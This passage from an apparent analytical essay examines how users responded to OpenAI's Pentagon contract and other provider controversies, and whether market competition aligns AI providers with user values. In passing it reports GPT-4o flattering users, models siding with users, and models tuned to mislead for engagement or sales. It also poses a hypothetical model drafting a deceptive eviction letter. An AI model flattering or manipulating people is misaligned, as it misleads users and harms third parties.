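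Sensor Tower published no counts, so these percentages don't show how many people left. If one user in 1,000 deletes ChatGPT on an ordinary day, tripling that rate for 16 days would mean an extra 3.2% of users deleting it. If the ordinary rate is one in 10,000, the extra share would be 0.3%. Deleting the app also doesn't close an account or cancel a subscription, and people can still use the website.

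Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and by another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. Most of Friday's rise probably came before people had heard about OpenAI's contract, so those new users were responding to Anthropic's refusal, or just to the news coverage, rather than leaving ChatGPT. ChatGPT's own downloads rose by 14% on Friday and fell by 13% on Saturday, ending near Thursday's level.

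Claude's in-app subscription revenue grew by 60% over the same two days. Paying for a subscription is better evidence of commitment than downloading the app.

Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday, but in Lee's data it didn't overtake ChatGPT in daily US downloads until Monday, March 2. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude ranked fifth on Google's app store that day and ChatGPT ranked second.

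### The boycott in proportion

QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants by March 2, according to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026). FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* later reported a claim of 2.5 million, which included people who had canceled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. Someone who shared a post but kept using ChatGPT would therefore count. The campaign eventually claimed four million on its website, an estimate that Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* traces to signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data".

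No outsider seems to have checked these totals. Even if all 2.5 million people had quit for good, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users.

Most American users had no subscription to cancel. An early March survey by Ipsos (2026) found that 31% of US adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, but only 4% paid for a plan themselves. Lee reports that ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week, so much of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Worldwide, daily use rose by 3% on Monday.

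The same movement of users was much larger relative to Claude's audience than to ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if only 1% of it had started using Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%. OpenAI would have had difficulty distinguishing a 1% loss from ordinary fluctuations.

### What lasted

The deletions continued for at least two weeks. Sensor Tower (2026) found that US uninstalls peaked in the week of March 9–15, at about three times the app's average. Determining whether people stayed away is harder and requires surveys that asked the same question before and after.

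SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) describes two such surveys of about 1,000 US adults each, one conducted February 5–9 and the other May 14–18. PPC Land (2026) published the results for each assistant.

| Assistant | Used in past week, February | Used in past week, May | Had heard of it, February | Had heard of it, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 43% | 88% | 90% |
| Gemini | 25% | 38% | 80% | 85% |
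| Copilot | 14% | 17% | 64% | 69% |
| Grok | 7% | 6% | 42% | 50% |
| Claude | 4% | 9% | 21% | 42% |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 4% | 25% | 34% |

Claude's share more than doubled, which is too large a change to be chance in samples of this size. But ChatGPT's share also rose, by seven points. The boycott may have slowed ChatGPT's growth in the United States but didn't reverse it.

Epoch AI (2026), a research group, ran three surveys with Ipsos in the weeks after the contract. The share of adults who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. Claude's use doesn't seem to have collapsed once the headlines faded. But each estimate is based on only 50 to 90 Claude users, and Epoch notes that the upward trend wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for testing ten services.

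Epoch AI's first survey began three days after the wave of uninstalls, so it doesn't show usage beforehand. The February figure from SSRS is a poor substitute, because combining the two would show Claude falling from 4% to 3% in the week it topped the App Store, probably because the two pollsters reach people differently. The series is also hard to extend, because Epoch AI changed the wording of several questions for its October survey (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026).

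Web traffic suggests that Google gained more than Anthropic. Claude's share of chatbot traffic rose from 2.2% to 6.02% in a single month, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*. But over a full year, ChatGPT's share fell by 24 percentage points while Gemini's rose by 19 and Claude's by less than 7, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026).

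ChatGPT had also begun losing market share before the boycott. On February 5, Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini's share of the app market had grown from 14.7% to 25.2% in a year. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer users. In May, ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026).

### Publicity, novelty and a better product

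Awareness of Claude among American adults rose from 21% to about 33% between early and mid-February, an increase of 58%. More than half of the increase shown in the table therefore came before OpenAI signed anything. The pollsters attributed the February rise partly to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and partly to the quarrel with the Pentagon, which was already public.

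eMarketer's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* attributes an 11% rise in Claude's daily users to the advertisements. By Lee's figures, daily US use grew by 27% over the three days from February 27 to March 1. The dispute therefore seems to have brought in more people than the Super Bowl did, though the advertisements may have made them readier to try Claude when it appeared in the news.

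Claude's weekly use also grew roughly in line with awareness of it. About 19% of the people who had heard of Claude used it weekly in February, and 21% did in May, so publicity alone could account for most of the increase. But much of that publicity was about Anthropic's refusal, so one can't neatly separate the effect of the publicity from the effect of the principle behind the refusal. People who learn of a product late are usually less keen on it than those who found it early, so the nearly steady rate may hide some increase in enthusiasm.

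The surveys through May show no drop in use. If novelty explained the growth, use should have dropped within weeks. An analyst quoted by eMarketer took a 20-point improvement in Claude's churn, the rate at which users leave, as a sign that people were finding lasting value in it. The improvement probably reflects the quality of the product at least as much as Anthropic's principles.

Claude was already improving before the dispute, and Axios mentions several product launches that had made it popular with businesses by then. Anthropic had also just released a feature for importing memories from other assistants, which made switching easier.

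Andrews (2026) argues in *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* that trust, not features, set off the migration. She is probably right about the trigger, since better software can't explain why four times as many people deleted ChatGPT on a Saturday as on the Friday before. But those who tried Claude may well have kept using it because they found it better.

Gemini is a rough comparison because it grew quickly without taking a similar stand. If Claude had grown at Gemini's rate, its share would have risen from 4% in February to about 6% in May, rather than the actual 9%. The three-point difference represents about 8 million adults. The Pentagon dispute, the advertising and Claude's own improvements would together have to account for it. Because each survey included so few Claude users, the true difference could easily be a couple of points larger or smaller. These people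 also may not have left ChatGPT, since they could use both.

### The return of GPT-4o

Some users have protested strongly to keep a model without citing any principle. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained on Reddit and elsewhere. Some found the new model curt, and others wrote as though they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying users.

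Users who complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o missed the older model's warm manner and, in some cases, a bond with it. Their preference was partly about values, because GPT-4o had become known in spring 2025 for flattering people. But few of the complaints were about what GPT-5 refused to do or the positions it took.

GPT-4o's return gave paying users an unusually clean choice between it and its successor, because both came at the same price, from the same company, and in an app that held their saved history. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Free users couldn't choose it, so if one user in eight pays, roughly the ratio in the Ipsos survey, the share would be about 0.8% of those who could.

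After five months, then, very few people were still choosing GPT-4o's manner over a more capable model. This probably understates how many had wanted that manner, because GPT-4o was no longer the default and OpenAI had added settings for personality and warmth. OpenAI removed GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. Some of its admirers may have been among those who deleted ChatGPT two weeks later.

No published figures seem to show how many people left ChatGPT for another provider in August 2025. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users that July and more than 900 million by March 2026, so new users far outnumbered any who left.

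### DeepSeek and Gemini

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to the best American ones. Journalists quickly showed that its assistant wouldn't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but the app still reached the top of Apple's US app chart. Most people had no plans to ask about the massacre, and those who did could ask another assistant.

By February 2026, only 1% of American adults used DeepSeek in a given week. Censorship may have put some people off, but worries about Chinese data laws may have too, and American companies had released better models by then. Usage rose to 4% by May, probably more because of DeepSeek's newer models than because of any change in what it will discuss.

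In February 2024, Gemini's image generator produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War and of America's founders. Critics accused Google of putting diversity ahead of historical accuracy. Google said the tool had overcorrected, and within days it stopped Gemini from generating images of people. It began restoring the feature about six months later. The surveys and traffic data above start too late to show whether any users left, but two years later Gemini was gaining more users than any other assistant in the SSRS surveys.

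| | OpenAI's Pentagon contract (2026) | Removal of GPT-4o (2025) | DeepSeek's censorship (2025) | Gemini's images (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users could see | News of a contract | A missing model and a cooler replacement | Refusals to discuss Tiananmen | False historical pictures |
| Values or conduct | The company's conduct | The model's manner, including how far it agrees with users | The model's values | The model's values, mixed with error |
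| Alternatives | Claude and Gemini, of similar quality | GPT-5, more capable but less warm | American models, the best of them mostly paid | Other image generators |
| Size | Uninstalls about three times normal | Loud protest, no measured departures | App reached first place regardless | No before-and-after figures |
| Duration | Uninstalls high for at least two weeks, Claude's gains still there in May | Days until its return, six months until it was gone for good | Ongoing | About six months without images of people |
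| Provider's response | Amended the contract | Restored the model for paying users | Kept the restrictions | Suspended the feature |

In the Pentagon case, dissatisfied users could easily find a rival of similar quality that had publicly taken a different position on the disputed issue. That may be why it is the only one of the four episodes with good evidence that users switched providers.

### Why OpenAI amended its contract

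In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain, which he called *voice*. A company loses money when customers leave, but it doesn't learn why from their leaving alone. Complaints can explain the problem, and companies take them more seriously when the people complaining could also leave. Loyal customers are more likely to try complaining first.

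OpenAI announced changes to its contract on March 2. The original text limited only the monitoring of "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that this would not have covered location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. The new text rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a new agreement to use its services.

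OpenAI couldn't have worked out these changes from its usage data. It had only about three days of figures, too few to show whether the losses would last, and users might have deleted the app to protest against surveillance, weapons, Brockman's donation or advertising. Critics had been much more specific. In his statement, Amodei had already identified the purchase of Americans' data as the gap in the law, and the amendment addressed that gap.

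Complaints therefore seem to have determined what OpenAI changed, while the loss of users probably made the change more urgent. Employees may have mattered too. Sam Altman first admitted in a message to his staff that the hurried deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and a company can replace a free user much more easily than a leading researcher.

OpenAI says the Pentagon had shared its aims all along and the new language only made them clearer. A Pentagon official similarly told Axios that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." If so, the protest changed the wording but not the policy. The new terms depend on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", so the two sides could still disagree about data on Americans that the military collects by accident.

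Users who wanted GPT-4o back, by contrast, could not get it from another company. Leaving would have punished OpenAI without restoring the model, so they had good reason to stay and complain. Their attachment also made them loyal in Hirschman's sense. OpenAI gave in within days, before departures could have cost it much.

Hirschman also warned that exit can weaken voice. When Nigerian businesses could send their goods by truck, the customers who would have complained most about the state railway left it, and its managers felt little pressure to improve. A boycott carries the same risk. The amendment leaves OpenAI free to negotiate a separate contract with the NSA, and if it does, many of the users most likely to object may no longer be its customers.

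## When competition between providers would serve users' values

Users who objected to OpenAI's Pentagon contract could move to Claude. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that competition could serve users more generally, even if every provider wants something different from what its users want. Their proof applies only to a market that differs from the real one in several ways.

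### Two drug companies and a doctor

In their main example, a doctor asks AI models which treatment to prescribe, and drug companies make or sponsor the models. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose there are two companies, and a sale is worth 0.2 to each on the scale that measures the benefit to the patient:

company A's aim = benefit to the patient + 0.2 if the doctor prescribes drug A

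company B's aim = benefit to the patient + 0.2 if the doctor prescribes drug B

Neither company wants quite what the doctor wants. But for either drug, the average of their aims is the benefit plus 0.1, so the drug with the higher average is also the one she would prefer.

The *convex hull* of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. For two points it is the line between them, and for three it is a triangle. The doctor's aims lie in the convex hull of the companies' aims, apart from the constant 0.1, which doesn't affect any choice. Collina and colleagues require this to hold at least approximately:

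| w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u | ≤ ε

Here the U's are the aims of the k providers, the w's are their weights, u is the user's aim and c is a constant. ε is the largest mismatch across every action the user could take and every state of the world.

A bias that all the providers share doesn't cancel out. Suppose some patients would do better with physiotherapy, which neither company sells. The average of the companies' aims now favors both drugs over physiotherapy by 0.1, and even with the best constant, equal weights leave a mismatch of 0.05. A user with moderate views might do well in a market with one left-leaning and one right-leaning provider, but if every provider profits when people chat for longer, no weighted average of their aims removes that interest. Flattery may be a shared bias too, since every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested tended to side with the user.

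### Why competition would work

In the theory, providers first commit to how their models will converse. The user sees these commitments, picks the model that will serve her best, and acts on what she learns from it. Each provider cares about what she does, even if she uses another provider's model. The researchers study *Nash equilibria*, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own model.

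Suppose the doctor is getting much worse advice than she would from a perfectly aligned model, one that shares her aims exactly. Either company could offer such a model, and she would switch to it. Because the average of the companies' aims matches hers, and she would be better off with good advice, at least one company would gain by offering it. In equilibrium, therefore, the doctor gets within 2ε of what an aligned model would give her, or within 0.1 in the physiotherapy example.

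Collina and colleagues also prove two versions in which the user consults every model before she decides. In the first, the same guarantee holds if an aligned model could lead her to the best action given everything she and the models know. The second allows for a less calculating user, who reports her beliefs honestly and chooses with some randomness, following the logit formula. It also assumes that her information overlaps with the models', so that having one makes the other less useful. The guarantee is weaker if the conversation is short or her choices are very random.

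Consulting several models isn't enough to serve users' values if the models' makers ignore one another. The paper illustrates this with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defense attorney. The defendant has a two-thirds chance of being guilty, and the judge gets 2 points for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. Her aims are exactly the sum of the two lawyers' aims. But if each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defense attorney presents half of the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge then averages 1.67 points. She would average 2 if she learned the full truth, but that happens only if the lawyers respond to each other.

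The researchers also tested whether a mix of imperfect models can come close to a person's aims. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios, treated its ratings as the user's, and created 100 imperfect copies by rewording its instructions. The best weighted combination of the copies had about 52% less error than the best single copy. In a similar test with films, where the target was the average rating from real viewers, the error fell by about 75%. The weights mattered, since a plain average of the models' film ratings did worse than the best single model.

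These tests support the idea that a good combination often exists, but they measure average error, and the theorem requires a limit on the worst error. Random differences between copies of one model are also more likely to cancel out than the commercial interests of companies in the same business. In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and adding a second provider usually helped her considerably.

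### Users who want different things

The first paper models a single user, who can represent many users only if they all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to users who want different things. Its results depend on whether providers can treat users differently. A provider with a *personalized* model commits to a separate way of conversing with each user, as an assistant with memory might. A provider with an *anonymous* model has to converse with everyone in the same way, as with an open model that anyone can download.

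For personalized models, the main condition is *Weak Market Alignment*, which has two requirements. First, each provider's aims are roughly a sum of separate terms, one for each user's decision. A drug company that aims for more prescriptions, perhaps giving more weight to some doctors, would meet this requirement. Second, each user's aims are close to a weighted combination of the providers' terms for her decision. The argument about the doctor then applies to each user separately, because a provider can improve its offer to her without changing what anyone else gets. Every user does nearly as well as she would with an aligned model that knew only what every relevant provider knows. If only one company knows about a side effect, doctors aren't guaranteed to hear of it.

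With anonymous models, the same condition can leave everyone badly off. Suppose Ana and Ben would both benefit from the same information. Provider 1 gains 1 point if Ana acts on it but loses 2 if Ben does, while provider 2 gains 1 from Ben and loses 2 from Ana. An anonymous model that informs one of them informs both, so each provider would lose 1 point overall by sharing the information, and neither does. With personalized models, provider 1 would inform Ana and provider 2 would inform Ben.

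For anonymous models, the proof requires *Strong Market Alignment*, which means that each provider's own aims are close to a weighted combination of the users' aims, and that every user's aims carry weight with at least one provider. When the match is exact, a provider never gains from a user's loss, which rules out the drug companies. The proof also requires another assumption, for example that a model can tell everyone all it knows. That may be reasonable for medical facts, but no single default on abortion is best for all users.

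New users can also make existing users worse off in an anonymous market. In one of the paper's examples, a provider tells its only user everything, and she gets 1 point. A second user then joins, whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, so it stops informing either of them and the first user's score falls to two-thirds. With personalized models, the first user keeps her guarantee.

Collina and colleagues checked both conditions against American survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Combinations of more models matched the groups' answers better. Among ideological groups, the match was consistently worst for very conservative Americans. Errors were roughly 30 to 40% larger for the strong condition than for the weak one. The models weren't competing for these groups, so the results show only how varied the models' answers were.

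In the theory, each user sees how the model will treat her and judges it by how well her decisions turn out. Personalization in today's assistants differs somewhat from this. In Timoneda's tests, GPT-5.5 gave liberals and conservatives different answers on abortion, and users weren't told that the answers varied this way.

### Would users switch?

Both papers' arguments depend on the user switching when a provider offers her a better-aligned model, which she can do only if she can tell which model is better aligned. In the theory, she knows every policy that applies to her and can work out how she would fare under it. The bookkeeper, however, would need thousands of messages to compare two assistants' refusal rates.

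The model a user switches to must also keep behaving as it did when she chose it. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that training is expensive and that a model's weights stay fixed after release. But a provider can still change a model's behavior by rewriting its instructions, as xAI did with Grok. The researchers accept that assistants may need a different theory if they change over time.

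Few people consult every model before each decision. Even those who use different assistants for different tasks may never ask two of them the same question. The theory is more realistic in the version where a user tries several models and then picks one, particularly when the user is an employer that runs a trial before signing a contract.

Neither paper includes price or differences in general capability, which is the most serious omission for the bundle problem. In the earlier example of two markets, even users who preferred model B's values were more likely to choose model A because it was more capable. In such a market, B's provider has less to gain from offering the values users want, and A's provider has little reason to match them. The theory therefore fits best where the leading models are about equally good at a task and cost about the same.

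More choice doesn't always help users either. In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study a market in which platforms pick models to offer and users pick platforms. In one example, two platforms serve two equally large groups of users, and each model has a quality score for each group.

| Model | Quality for group 1 | Quality for group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.35 |
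| Second | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Third, added later | 0.91 | 0.77 |

At first, one platform offers the first model and the other offers the second. Each group uses the platform that suits it, and average quality is 0.85. Once the third model exists, both platforms adopt it, and the average falls to 0.84. Group 2 would still prefer the second model, but a platform that went back to it would lose all of group 1 and get a lower payoff. Wei and colleagues also give conditions under which an extra platform does no harm, so their example shows only that competition can do harm.

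### The customers who might leave

In the example from Wei and colleagues, the group that loses is no larger than the other one. A majority can lose too, for a reason Spence identified in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). When a monopolist chooses a product's quality as well as its price, the price can't reflect how much quality matters to customers who would buy the product anyway. The firm has most reason to please the *marginal* customer, who is on the verge of leaving. In work that covers newspapers and credit cards, Veiga and Weyl similarly find that the most profitable choice caters to marginal users rather than average ones.

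Suppose a provider without close rivals has 1,000 potential subscribers and must decide whether its assistant will warn people who describe risky plans. Six hundred settled users would pay up to $30 a month for the assistant with warnings and $25 without them. The other 400, who are wavering, would pay up to $16 with warnings and $20 without. The provider charges everyone the same price, and serving them costs nothing.

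| Default | Price | Subscribers | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | $30 | 600 | $18,000 |
| Warnings | $16 | 1,000 | $16,000 |
| No warnings | $25 | 600 | $15,000 |
| No warnings | $20 | 1,000 | $20,000 |

The provider earns most by leaving the warnings out and charging $20. Yet the 60% of users who want warnings together value them at $3,000 a month, while the wavering users would pay a total of $1,600 to avoid them. The settled users don't cancel, because the assistant is worth $25 to them and they pay only $20. With 1,000 satisfied customers, the provider could easily conclude that hardly anyone wants warnings.

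A rival with an equally capable assistant could fix this by offering warnings at the same price, which would make each settled user $5 a month better off. But if switching takes a user $180 worth of time, as in the bookkeeper's case, the gain would take three years to make up for it. Spence's problem can therefore persist in a market with several providers if enough users find it hard to leave. A setting that let each user turn warnings on or off would solve the problem, at no cost to the provider in this example.

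It is hard to say which users are marginal in the real market. They may be newcomers who care mostly about price. But if they are mostly opinionated people who read chatbot comparisons, they will pull a model's defaults on contested issues toward their own views.

### People who aren't customers

Even a market that gave every user what she wanted could harm other people. Suppose a landlord asks a model for a letter telling a tenant to leave by Friday, although her lease lets her stay until spring. A model that shared his aims would write a convincing one. He would be pleased and the provider would keep his subscription, but the tenant might lose her home. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality* because it falls on someone outside the transaction.

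Stronger competition doesn't protect the tenant. If one provider refuses to write the letter, the landlord can go to another, and the easier it is for him to compare and switch, the sooner he will find one that agrees. The guarantees in both of Collina and colleagues' papers concern how well users do by their own standards, so they don't cover the tenant, who isn't a user.

The same conflict can arise on a larger scale when businesses use models to win over the public, because a shop may be very satisfied with a model that helps it mislead customers. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a paper on models that compete for audiences, warns that a model isn't aligned with truthfulness, safety or democratic well-being if it adopts strategies simply because they raise approval or engagement. It adds that providers have strict safeguards for elections but no comparable limits on tuning models for sales or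 social media.

A defender of the market can reply that the law should deal with these harms and leave everything else to users. Fraud and harassment are illegal whether or not someone uses an AI model to commit them. Laws also apply to all providers, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. In a democracy, the tenant has a vote on the law, but she has no say in a company's refusal policy. If providers tried to prevent every harm themselves, they would also refuse many harmless requests, such as a novelist's request for help with a murder scene.

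This reply is strong for serious harms that a court can trace to someone. It is weaker when the victim never learns what happened. For example, the tenant may believe the letter and move out. Many harms are also too small or too widespread for anyone to sue over, such as thousands of slightly misleading product descriptions. Lawmakers could require providers to prevent some of these, but then lawmakers, rather than users' choices, would decide part of how models behave.

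People also disagree about which harms the law should forbid. A Thai official might approve of Claude's refusal to write a pamphlet against the king, while a protester in Bangkok might condemn it. Both have a stake in whether Claude refuses, even if neither subscribes to it.
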